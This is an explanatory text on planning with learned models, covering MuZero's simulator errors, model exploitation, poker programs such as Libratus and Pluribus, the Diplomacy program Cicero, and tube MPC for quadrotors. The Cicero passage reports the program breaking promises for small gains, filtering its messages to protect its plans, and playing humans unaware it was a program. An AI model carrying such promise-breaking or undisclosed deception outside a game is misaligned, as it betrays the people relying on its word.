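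With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although AlphaZero was given the rules. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The previous best program, R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. R2D2 is *model-free*, meaning it learns what to do directly from experience, without a simulator. MuZero did worse than the human tester in six games, and it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that the program gets little reward to learn from.

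Schrittwieser and colleagues then varied the amount of search. In Go, they trained MuZero with about 0.1 seconds of search per move and tested it with up to ten seconds. It kept improving with more search time and matched AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect simulator. In Atari, they trained MuZero with 50 simulations per move. Scores rose only slightly with more search, levelled off at around 100 simulations and then fell a little. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, when it just follows its action probabilities.

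"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" suggests that search helped the trained MuZero less in Atari than in Go because the learned simulator is less accurate in Atari. Another reason may be that, by the end of training, the action probabilities already contain most of what search could add. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move during training, fewer than the eight possible actions, but it did much better with more.

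### How MuZero judges unfamiliar policies

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested MuZero's learned simulator. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. None of these tasks involves chance, so the true return of any action sequence is easy to compute.

The errors in the simulator's values were close to zero for short sequences but grew steadily up to the five or ten steps used in training, even for the policy that had collected the data. There had been some reason to expect accurate values because, as He and colleagues note, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) had shown that a simplified version of MuZero's loss limits how far the simulator can be from value equivalence.

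The simulator's predictions were less accurate for other behaviour. He and colleagues ranked all sequences of four or eight actions by how likely MuZero was to take them, and found larger errors in the predicted returns of less likely sequences. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, simulators from early in training also gave inaccurate predictions for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search will not find a better policy if the simulator predicts a poor return for it.

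To see how much planning the simulator could support, the researchers removed the value function and estimated the value of each new state with random rollouts in the simulator. They also tried the search without MuZero's action probabilities to guide it. With the learned simulator, this unguided search worked to some extent in the pole-balancing task and failed completely in the other two. Search guided by the probabilities did better, but in Breakout it never beat following those probabilities without searching.

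This test is harsher than normal play. With its value function, MuZero's search beat the raw action probabilities in all three tasks. In AlphaZero, these probabilities save time by directing the search toward promising moves. The test shows that in MuZero they also keep the search near actions for which the simulator is fairly accurate.

### Model exploitation

*Model exploitation*, a form of the optimizer's curse, occurs when a planner picks a plan because the simulator is wrong about it. Suppose the delivery robot's recordings contain no glass doors, and its simulator predicts that the robot can drive through one. The planner tries thousands of routes, and the one through the glass may well be the shortest, so the planner chooses it.

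In a game, training partly corrects such mistakes, because MuZero tries the overrated move, loses points, and learns from the result. A robot can learn about glass doors the same way, but it has to break one first. If that damage is unacceptable, designers have to prevent the planner from relying on the simulator's errors before the robot acts.

One way is to train several simulators, an *ensemble*, on different random samples of the same data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and often differ where data are scarce. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues pick a member at random for each simulated step, so a policy cannot do well by relying on a single member's mistakes. They cite several earlier studies in which ensembles reduced exploitation. Their own experiments combine an ensemble with short rollouts and never remove the ensemble, so they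 do not show how much it contributes. If the data lack the relevant case, all the members can be wrong in the same way.

Another way is to keep the planner close to familiar actions. Sikchi and colleagues explicitly constrain their planner to action sequences whose distribution stays close to that of a separately learned policy. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *TD-M(PC)²* that this restricts exploration. They studied TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots that looks a few steps ahead and then relies on a value function. The planner collects the data, but the value function is supposed to evaluate a separate learned policy. That policy may prefer actions the planner never takes, so nothing corrects the value estimates for those actions. TD-MPC2 overestimated the policy's value by 15% when a simple one-legged robot had to stand, and by 2,159% when a humanoid with 61 controls had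 to run.

A small example from their paper shows why more planning does not remove such errors. Suppose the value function overrates one of two final states. A planner that looks one step ahead and starts near the good state always finds it, so it never visits the overrated state or corrects its estimate. When it later starts near the overrated state, it goes there. An agent without lookahead would have made and corrected this mistake much earlier.

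Lin and colleagues constrain the learned policy instead of the planner. They train the policy to stay close to the actions the planner has taken, and report large improvements on the humanoid tasks. Either constraint can also make a measured error bound more credible, since the test data then resemble the plans. However, the agent may miss a better plan that is unlike anything it has done.

### How far ahead to look with a learned simulator

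Janner and colleagues limit the length of the rollouts instead. Their agent stores the real states it has visited, starts many short rollouts from them, and trains its policy on the simulated results rather than planning while it acts. Because each rollout is short and starts from a real state, errors can build up over only a few steps, however long the task is.

On a simulated four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to reach the performance that its model-free counterpart reached after 3 million. For a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from one step to fifteen during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but gave worse results, and with 500 steps the agent could not learn effectively. To check for exploitation, the researchers compared the predicted and real returns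 of policies for the hopper. The two were closely correlated, and across all the tasks the simulator tended to underestimate returns.

A bound from Sikchi and colleagues explains why a middle horizon can be best. The previous section gave the part that comes from the value function's largest error, ε_V. With a learned simulator whose total variation error is at most ε per step, and a search that finds the best simulated plan, the loss compared with perfect play is at most

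2/(1 − γᴴ) · [ε · (R · Σ tγᵗ + HγᴴV) + γᴴε_V],

where the sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1, R is the largest reward per step and V is the largest possible value. The terms with ε come from the first section's argument about separating rollouts: a separation can cost up to R at each step and up to V at the end of the plan.

Suppose the delivery robot gets a single reward of 1 when it reaches the lift, so that R and V are both 1. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.001 and ε_V = 0.01, the bound is as follows:

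| Horizon H | From the value function | From the simulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.018 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.084 | 0.094 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.130 | 0.133 |

Planning five steps ahead is the best choice here, because a shorter plan relies too much on the value function and a longer one too much on the simulator.

The result depends on the rewards, so a designer cannot choose the right horizon from the two error figures alone. If the robot could earn up to 1 at every step, V would be 10, and the simulator's part would be 0.18 at every horizon. Looking further ahead would then always tighten the bound, as long as the search could still find the best plan.

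Janner and colleagues found a similar limit. Their first bound for rollouts of length k was best at k = 0, which means not using the simulator at all. They then measured the simulator's error on policies that differed from the one that had collected its data, and used that error in a second bound. This bound can favour short rollouts only if the simulator's error per step is smaller than the change in the policy since the data were collected. With γ = 0.99, a policy change of 0.1 and a simulator error of 0.09, the best length is eleven steps. But this only lowers the bound from 2,000 to 1,989, and no return can exceed 100, so the support for short rollouts comes from the experiments.

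A single horizon for the whole task can also be wasteful, because a simulator may be accurate in a corridor and inaccurate on stairs. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lets the horizon depend on the state. The agent treats the distance between the predicted and real next states as if it were a reward, and learns to predict how much of it will accumulate over the next h steps. It then averages the value estimates from all horizons, weighting each in proportion to exp(−predicted error/τ), where a smaller τ penalizes error more. With τ = 1 and predicted errors of 0, 1 and 3 for horizons of zero, one and two steps, the weights are 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%.

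They tested this in a maze of four rooms with a simulator that was perfect in three of them and predicted random positions in the fourth. The agent learned to use longer horizons where the simulator was accurate and short ones in the fourth room. It did better than a model-free agent, while an agent with a fixed horizon failed to learn. But the error estimates come from recorded moves, so they are least reliable in places the agent has never been, where a robot would need them most.

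### The dispute over compounding error

Practitioners often blame compounding error when a learned simulator fails. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) gives an example from a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The simulator predicts the next image from the current one alone, so it cannot tell which way a bullseye is moving, but it can predict everything else perfectly. Hitting a target anywhere earns points, so a misplaced bullseye should hardly matter by itself. However, the first misplaced bullseye produces an image unlike any in the training data, the next prediction adds more errors, and after a few steps whole targets disappear. This makes the simulator practically useless for planning, even though it has the lowest possible one-step error.

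Jiang blames the one-step error rather than compounding. He argues that compounding cannot explain why simulators do worse than model-free methods, because the worst-case loss from planning with a simulator, as a share of the largest possible return, grows in proportion to the effective horizon, while for popular model-free methods it often grows with the square of that horizon. He also cites Talvitie's impossible images, because most predicted images would have been possible if the one-step error had been small in total variation.

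Jiang's explanation fits the spaceship game well, because a misplaced bullseye is enough to make the total variation error large. Practitioners are right that such rollouts become unreliable, and short rollouts are a sensible precaution for anyone who already has such a simulator. But if Jiang is right, changing the simulator's training loss is the better long-term remedy.

Talvitie's own remedy is of this kind. He trains the simulator to return from its own flawed predictions to the correct next state. For deterministic worlds and action sequences that do not depend on the state, he proves that the resulting error measure bounds the error in predicted values more tightly than one-step error does. In random worlds, the method can penalize a perfect simulator, because a simulated coin may land heads when the recorded one landed tails.

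MuZero's loss has a similar weakness, which Jiang demonstrates with a simplified version that checks only rewards. For example, a robot enters a hall with two doors, one of which is open at random. The open door gives a reward of 1 and the closed one gives 0, and the recorded robot chose at random. A perfect simulator also opens a random door, but often not the one that was open in the recording, so its squared error averages 0.5. A wrong simulator in which both doors always give 0.5 has an error of only 0.25, so training favors it. Its value for the hall is 0.5, although a robot that looks before choosing can always get 1. Replanning in the hall would help, but the robot might never go there if another route had a predicted value of 0.7.

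In environments without chance, the loss leads to the right simulator given unlimited data, but Jiang proves that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. The loss applies to whole sequences of actions, and a sequence can be rare even if every step in it is common. With two actions per step, a particular sequence of twenty appears about once in a million random recordings. MuZero eases the problem by unrolling only five steps and by also training on values. Jiang's argument still fits the measurements by He and colleagues, whose simulators were worst on the sequences that MuZero rarely took.

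### Successors of MuZero

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives MuZero a chapter and lists EfficientZero, Gumbel MuZero, Sampled MuZero and Stochastic MuZero as its successors. Gumbel MuZero plays Go well with as few as two or four simulations per move. Stochastic MuZero extends the method to environments that involve chance, which the original MuZero paper left to future work.

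Some later systems also give the hidden state a target. TD-MPC2, for example, trains each predicted hidden state to match the encoding of the real next observation. He and colleagues expected that such targets might help a simulator generalise from little data, but did not test this. Even a perfect simulator would not be enough where the planner's measure of progress is poor, as in the robot-arm experiments in the first section.

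MuZero's original method also leaves out games with hidden information, such as poker, where a player cannot work out the state from what it has observed.

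## Poker and Diplomacy programs: planning when other players respond

Poker is hard to plan for because cards are hidden and because opponents who notice a habit in a program's play can adapt to exploit it. When they do, ordinary lookahead can fail even in a tiny game with exact rules.

### Why a one-move search fails at rock-paper-scissors

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 2 points if either player chose scissors and 1 point otherwise, and the loser loses the same amount. Suppose Anna secretly writes down her move and Ben then chooses his. The best strategy for both is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. This is a *Nash equilibrium*: neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

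Suppose Anna uses a program that looks one move ahead. A chess program evaluates the position after each move by assuming that both sides play well from there, so Anna's program assumes that Ben will play his equilibrium strategy. Her moves then have these values:

- rock: −1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0
- paper: 1 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0
- scissors: −2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 0

Every move is worth 0, so every mixture of moves is also worth 0, and the search gives no basis for choosing the 40/40/20 mixture over always playing rock. But if Anna always plays rock, Ben can switch to paper and win every time.

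Exploitability measures how bad such a mistake is. Anna's expected result at equilibrium is 0, so her exploitability is her average loss per game to the best possible reply. If she always plays rock, that is 1 point. If she plays each move a third of the time, Ben's best reply is rock, which wins 2 points a third of the time and loses 1 point a third of the time, so her exploitability is 1/3. The equilibrium mixture has an exploitability of 0.

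In this game, unlike in chess, the value of a position depends on how likely a player was to reach it. The more often Anna plays rock, the more often Ben should play paper, and the less the position after rock is worth to her.

### Letting the opponent choose where the search stops

Brown and colleagues' remedy gives the opponent one more choice at the search limit. The program stores several values for each position at that limit, one for each *continuation strategy* the opponent might follow for the rest of the game. The opponent picks the strategy, but must pick the same one in all positions that look identical to them.

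Suppose Ben's continuations are "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". If Anna plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, she earns p − 2s against the first, 2s − r against the second and 2r − 2p against the third. To avoid losing to any of them, she needs p ≥ 2s, 2s ≥ r and r ≥ p, which together require r = p = 2s. A search one move deep now finds the right mixture of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

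The list of continuations has to include the replies that would beat a bad strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list contained only the equilibrium strategy and "always paper", the search could settle on always playing scissors, which loses to rock every time. Brown and colleagues prove that a long enough list leads to equilibrium play in two-player *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A complete list for poker would be far too long, so they use ten continuations or fewer. The opponent can choose a different continuation in each situation they can tell apart, so ten continuations in a hundred such situations allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

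They tested the method in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with private cards, shared cards and four rounds of betting. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a *big blind* (a forced bet) per hand. The program, Modicum, lost to a former champion program, Baby Tartanian8, by 10 ± 8 of these units when it stored one value per position, and won by 6 ± 5 when it stored several. The same change improved its result against another champion, Slumbot, from −1 ± 15 to 11 ± 9. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Modicum ran on an ordinary four-core processor.

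### How recomputing a strategy can make it worse

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so programs first solve a simplified game that treats similar hands and similar bets as identical. The solution is a rough strategy for the whole game, called a *blueprint*. To compute it, a program plays against itself and works out how much more each alternative action would have earned. It adds up these differences, called "regret", and chooses actions with higher totals more often. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium.

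The simplification is a kind of model error, even though the program has the exact rules. A program can reduce this error by computing a more detailed strategy during play for the rest of the game, called the *subgame*. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), Brown and Sandholm use a coin game to show how this can go wrong.

Anna tosses a coin and only she sees the result. She can sell the coin, which earns her $0.50 if it is heads and costs her $0.50 if it is tails. Or she can play on, and Ben then either guesses the result or forfeits. Anna loses $1 if he guesses right and wins $1 if he guesses wrong or forfeits. Ben's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Playing on is then worth as much to Anna as selling, whichever side came up, and she earns nothing on average.

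Suppose Ben has a poor blueprint in which he guesses heads 50% of the time, guesses tails 25% and forfeits 25%. Anna can earn $0.50 on average against it. In the same blueprint, Anna plays on with heads 75% of the time and with tails 50% of the time. When she plays on, Ben therefore calculates a 60% chance of heads and decides always to guess heads. But Anna doesn't have to follow his blueprint, and if she sells every heads and plays on with every tails, she earns $0.75 on average, so recomputing his strategy has made Ben more exploitable.

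*Safe subgame solving* prevents this. Ben first works out the most Anna could earn by playing on against his blueprint, which is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. He may change his strategy only if she can earn no more than this in either case. The *subgame margin* in each case is the most she could earn before the change minus the most she could earn after it. If Ben stops forfeiting and guesses heads with probability q, Anna earns 1 − 2q by playing on with heads and 2q − 1 with tails. The margins are therefore 2q − 1 and 1.5 − 2q. Neither is negative when q is between 0.5 and 0.75, so Ben is then no more exploitable than before.

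Moravcik et al. (2016) point out in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games* that a rule that only forbids negative margins may return the blueprint. Their method maximizes the smallest margin. In the coin game, this gives q = 0.625, with both margins at $0.25. The choice among permissible solutions still matters. In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) improve the results by using stricter definitions of equilibrium.

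Brown and Sandholm also take into account what the opponent gave up earlier. Anna could have sold heads for $0.50, so Ben loses nothing if he lets her earn up to $0.50 by playing on with heads. With this allowance, the smallest margin is largest at q = 0.5. The results for the coin game are:

| Ben's strategy | Guesses heads | Anna's value of playing on, heads | Anna's value of playing on, tails | Ben's exploitability |
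|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% (forfeits 25%) | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe recomputation | 100% | −$1 | $1 | $0.75 |
| Largest smallest margin | 62.5% | −$0.25 | $0.25 | $0.375 |
| The same, allowing for the sale | 50% | $0 | $0 | $0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 25% | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |

### Evidence from Libratus

Ben could find the equilibrium strategy if he knew what playing on would be worth to Anna against his best strategy, instead of against his blueprint. Poker programs have to estimate these values. In their paper on Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit hold'em, Brown and Sandholm (2017) prove that if every estimate is off by at most Δ, the recomputed strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than that of the best strategy for that part of the game. If Ben's estimates are within $0.10 of the true values, his expected loss against a perfect opponent is at most $0.20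 more than it has to be.

This bound holds even if the opponent changes how they play, whereas an error rate measured from past behaviour may not. But Δ must be at least as large as the worst estimation error for any hand, and in full-size poker nobody can calculate the exact values needed to check that.

Brown and Sandholm could calculate exploitability in a smaller game that ends after the second betting round. They varied how finely the blueprint distinguished hands, by sorting them into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. Exploitability, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, was:

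| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe recomputation | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Largest smallest margin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Estimated values | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe recomputation did better than the strictly safe method on the two coarser blueprints, but it made the best blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. Testing only the coarser blueprints would not have revealed this problem.

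The method in the last row also accounts for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose a program estimates that two of its opponent's possible hands are worth 1 and 10 to the opponent. One new strategy would reduce these values to 0.99 and 9.99, and another would change them to 1.01 and 0. A strict rule rejects the second strategy because its margin on the first hand is −0.01. But if the estimate of 10 could easily be off by 1, the second strategy is much safer. The method treats each estimate as a range of possible values, so a tiny violation no longer outweighs a large improvement.

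Opponents can also make bets that the simplified game leaves out. Earlier programs rounded such a bet to a size the simplified game included. In another test game, a rounding method had an exploitability of 1,465, while solving a new subgame after each such bet reduced this to 119.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four top professionals, who were playing for $200,000 in prize money. It won by 147 ± 77 thousandths of a big blind per hand. One module used the opponents' bets to decide which missing parts of Libratus's blueprint to fill in. Because Libratus repaired weaknesses during the match, its win is weaker evidence about the strength of any fixed strategy.

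### What is lost with six players

In a two-player zero-sum game between Anna and Ben, Ben can only gain what Anna loses, so a limit on his gain is also a limit on her loss. This isn't true with a third player, Carla, because Anna could change her strategy in a way that makes Ben worse off and still lose money to Carla.

Equilibrium strategies also lose their guarantee when there are more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player picks their point from a different equilibrium, the players will probably not be evenly spaced.

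Brown and Sandholm therefore judged Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit hold'em, by its results against people. Pluribus computed its blueprint strategy in eight days on one 64-core server. After the first betting round, it also searches during play. Where the search stops, each player still in the hand can choose among four strategies for the rest of it: the blueprint, or versions of the blueprint that fold, call or raise more often. Before playing its actual hand, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it might hold, because opponents would learn to fold if it bet only with the best possible hand.

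In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against professionals from a pool of 13, five at a time. Each professional had won more than $1 million at poker, and they shared $50,000 according to their results. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97 thousandths, so Pluribus was probably better than its opponents, but by an uncertain amount.

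In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information about who their opponents were, so they could not collude. Pluribus won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Its lead was statistically significant against Elias but not against Ferguson.

Pluribus won at a fairly steady rate over the 12 days, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that the professionals found no weakness to exploit. KataGo faced a much harder test, against adversaries that could run its network. Brown and Sandholm mention that people learned to beat programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II after playing them more. They published only pseudocode for Pluribus because people play poker for money, which makes an attack like the one on KataGo harder to attempt.

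Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and does not try to exploit weak opponents, because doing so usually makes a strategy exploitable itself. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) studies how a program could compute strategies that exploit opponents in large games, including for play beyond its search limit. Such a program could win more from predictable opponents, but it would depend more on its predictions of how they play.

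### How hard these problems are in general

Hidden information makes planning hard even for a single agent. If the agent sees the full state, its plan needs one action for each state and time step. If it sees only part of the state, the best action may depend on everything it has observed so far. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, the agent must choose an action for each of 31 observation histories, which gives 2³¹ possible plans, or about two billion. Two agents that observe different things have about 5 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans.

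Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan for one such agent over a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists believe no fast general method exists for these problems. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that if the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always determine whether a sufficiently good plan exists.

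Planning is harder still for several agents with separate observations, even if they share a goal. A single agent can summarise its history as a belief about the current state, but when there are two agents, each also needs a belief about what the other has seen. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that the problem is *NEXP-complete* for two or more agents, which means that the running time of any general method grows faster than any polynomial. All these results concern the worst case, so particular problems may be much easier.

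Agents with conflicting goals add another difficulty. Brown and Sandholm note that nobody knows a fast general method for finding an equilibrium in two-player games that are not zero-sum, and that three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard.

### Cicero: predicting what people will do

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate in private, then submit their orders at the same time, and nobody has to keep a promise. A program that learns only by playing against itself may develop habits that no human ally would understand. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report that a self-play method did poorly with several human players, although it was superhuman in two-player versions of the game. They suggest that self-play may have been enough for six-player poker because poker offers few opportunities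 to cooperate.

Their program, Cicero, combines a language model with a planner. From records of human games, it learned an *anchor policy* τ, which predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation. But people don't always do what they usually do, especially when they could gain a lot from breaking a promise. The planner therefore assumes that each player maximises

expected value − λ · (distance of their policy from τ).

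The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger λ keeps the prediction closer to typical human behaviour and gives less weight to the player's interests. Given predictions of what the other players will do, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to τ(*a*) · exp(Q(*a*)/λ), where Q(*a*) is the action's expected value. Cicero updates the predictions repeatedly because each player's best action depends on what the others do.

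Suppose England has promised to retreat, and the anchor policy gives it a 90% chance of retreating and a 10% chance of attacking. Attacking is worth 0.1 more to England. With λ = 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 11%. With λ = 0.1 it is 23%, and with λ = 0.01 it is almost 100%. The prediction depends heavily on λ, and neither the game's rules nor the formula limits how far a real player may depart from the prediction. Planners for self-driving cars have a similar problem with other drivers.

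Cicero then chooses its own action with a λ of only 0.003. In England's position, it would break the promise for any gain above about 0.007. It gives its language model its planned orders so that its messages match them, and filters out messages that would harm its plan.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe how Cicero, playing France, responded to three possible replies after proposing peace to England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and withdrew its own fleet. When England sent a hostile reply, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack, and attacked. When England demanded that Cicero also leave two territories, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable.

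Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, against 82 people who did not know one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes contradicted its own plans, and that it modeled how a conversation would affect the current turn but not relationships later in the game.

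In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues examined whether Cicero's success came from its negotiating. They ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. The best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, to a copy's total, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Silence may affect copies of Cicero less than it affects people, so this test alone does not show that messages were useless against humans.

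Wongkamjan and colleagues also held two dozen games with human players, including some of the best. Cicero won nearly all of them but was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans. Players could also reliably identify it as a program, although hardly anyone in the 2022 league had suspected it was one. The researchers had asked their players to look out for an AI, while the league's players had no reason to suspect one and only five minutes per turn to negotiate.

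## A quadrotor that keeps a computed distance from obstacles

Planning is easier for a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, than for a Diplomacy program, because walls stay where they are and the wind does not respond to the quadrotor's plans. Gusts and modelling errors still push the quadrotor off its planned path, but engineers can often bound the size of each push. *Tube model predictive control* converts that bound into a distance the plan must keep from obstacles.

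### How feedback limits the error

The planner simulates the quadrotor without disturbances. In flight, a feedback controller measures how far the quadrotor is from the planned path and steers it back. Engineers calculate how far it can stray despite this feedback, and the planner keeps the path at least that far from every obstacle. The region around the path that the quadrotor cannot leave is called the *tube*, and shrinking the permitted region by the tube's width is called *constraint tightening*.

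Suppose a quadrotor flying straight towards a wall can travel 5 m before touching it. In each step, feedback halves the distance between the quadrotor's actual and planned positions, and then a disturbance adds at most 0.1 m. If this error starts at zero, it is at most 0.1 m after one step, 0.15 m after two and 0.175 m after three. This limit approaches 0.2 m but never exceeds it, because halving 0.2 m and then adding 0.1 m gives 0.2 m again. A plan that stops after 4.8 m therefore cannot end in a collision.

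Without feedback, the error could grow by 0.1 m per step and reach 1 m after ten steps, so the plan would have to stop at 4 m.

The planner also tightens the limits on thrust, tilt and speed, because the feedback controller could not correct anything if the plan already used the motors' full power.

Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025), in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, describe a version that wastes less space. Each new plan starts from the measured position, where the error is zero, and the margin grows along the plan. If feedback shrinks the error at a rate ρ and disturbances add at most w̄ per second, the tube's size after t seconds is

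s(t) = (1 − e^(−ρt)) · w̄/ρ.

It never exceeds w̄/ρ, so feedback that works twice as fast halves the final margin, provided that w̄ stays the same.

### Why the plan must end somewhere safe

A plan can keep the quadrotor far enough from the wall at every step and still lead to a crash. Suppose the quadrotor can brake at 2 m/s² and its plan ends at 4.5 m with a speed of 2 m/s. Stopping from there takes another metre, so the quadrotor will hit the wall if it follows the plan to the end. By then the planner will find no permissible plan, so the quadrotor will have no safe command.

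*Recursive feasibility* guarantees that if a permissible plan exists now, one will exist every time the quadrotor replans. Designers achieve this by requiring each plan to end in a *terminal set*, a set of states from which a known controller can keep the quadrotor safe indefinitely. Hovering at least 0.2 m from the wall would qualify. The quadrotor normally replans before it reaches the end of a plan, but if it finds nothing better, it can follow the rest of the old plan and then hover.

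After one step, however, a disturbance may have moved the quadrotor 0.1 m from where the old plan predicted. The growing margin leaves just enough room for this. The old plan kept 0.15 m clear at its second step, which is now one step ahead, so the new plan must keep 0.1 m clear there. Feedback will have halved the displacement to 0.05 m by then, which leaves exactly the required 0.1 m. The same calculation works for every later step.

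The guarantee also requires a permissible plan at the start and obstacles that behave as assumed. Benders and colleagues point out that a moving obstacle can block the old plan. The designer could assume a region that contains the obstacle at each future time, but this works mainly where movements are predictable. Otherwise, the plans become very cautious.

### Estimating the bounds from flight data

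The example assumed a limit of 0.1 m. Benders, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation*, criticise the common practice of guessing such limits. They mention quadrotor experiments by Singh and colleagues, which demonstrated safety on real hardware but used heuristic margins of over half a metre. Fixed margins are still in use. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) enlarges each obstacle by 0.35 m and assumes that gusts accelerate its simulated quadrotor by at most 1.5 m/s².

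Benders, Köhler and colleagues estimate the limits from recorded flights instead:

1. They record the motor commands and noisy measurements from four simulated flights, which follow circles and figures of eight in both directions.
2. For each short stretch of the recording, an optimiser finds the smallest disturbances and measurement errors that together explain the measurements. "Smallest" means the lowest weighted sum of squares.
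3. They adjust the weights to match how much the estimates vary, and repeat the second step.
4. They draw a box around all the estimated disturbances. Its centre is a constant bias, which they add to the simulator, and its width gives the disturbance bound.

If the measured position jumps by a centimetre, the wind may have moved the quadrotor or the sensor may be wrong. The researchers cannot fully separate these causes using the recordings, and the answer depends on the starting weights. They therefore assume that the sensor's error bounds are known, for instance from a data sheet. In their experiments, they used the same bounds they had used to generate the noise. The position bound was 0.05 mm, which few sensors on a flying robot could match.

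A second optimisation produced the feedback controller and its margins. The controller worked, but the researchers found the margins "overly conservative", so they kept the controller and measured the constants for the margins in further simulated flights. This gave ρ = 12.5 per second and w̄ = 0.0337. They also added a constant allowance of 0.00345 for errors in the quadrotor's estimate of its own state.

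With these values, the tube's size approaches 0.0337/12.5 = 0.0027 and reaches 95% of that within a quarter of a second. Adding the constant allowance brings the total to about 0.0062. This total combines errors in position, speed and angle, so it is not a distance in metres, and the paper does not give the factor that converts it. Uncertainty about the quadrotor's present state accounts for 56% of the final margin, so better localisation could help a lot, as with the delivery robot in the first section.

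In the final test, the simulated quadrotor flew past an obstacle to its goal and stayed inside the tube. The planner always found a permissible plan. Preparation took about 62 minutes on a laptop, with 57 minutes spent estimating the disturbances, five designing the controller and about half a minute calibrating the margins. The researchers do not report how long each plan took to compute during the flight, although the tracking planner has to produce one every hundredth of a second.

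### How far to trust the estimated bounds

The test involves real model error, because the physics simulator that stood in for the world differs in structure from the planner's simulator. But the procedure used information that would not be available on a real flight. The researchers knew the exact noise bounds, and they stopped the estimation after two rounds because the estimated disturbance bounds were then closest, on average, to the true ones. They also needed the quadrotor's true state to calibrate the constant allowance, and they acknowledge that a real quadrotor would have to use the more conservative allowance from the optimisation.

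The recorded flights were gentle too. The permitted tilt was less than 6°, and each rotor's thrust had to stay within about 8% of what hovering requires. The estimated bounds may not hold in faster flight.

Even under identical conditions, a box around past disturbances may not contain the next one. If two flights are equally long and take place in the same weather, the largest disturbance is as likely to occur in the second as in the first, so a bound set at the largest disturbance in the first has a 50% chance of being exceeded in the second. With nine recorded flights, the chance that the tenth exceeds the bound is still 10%.

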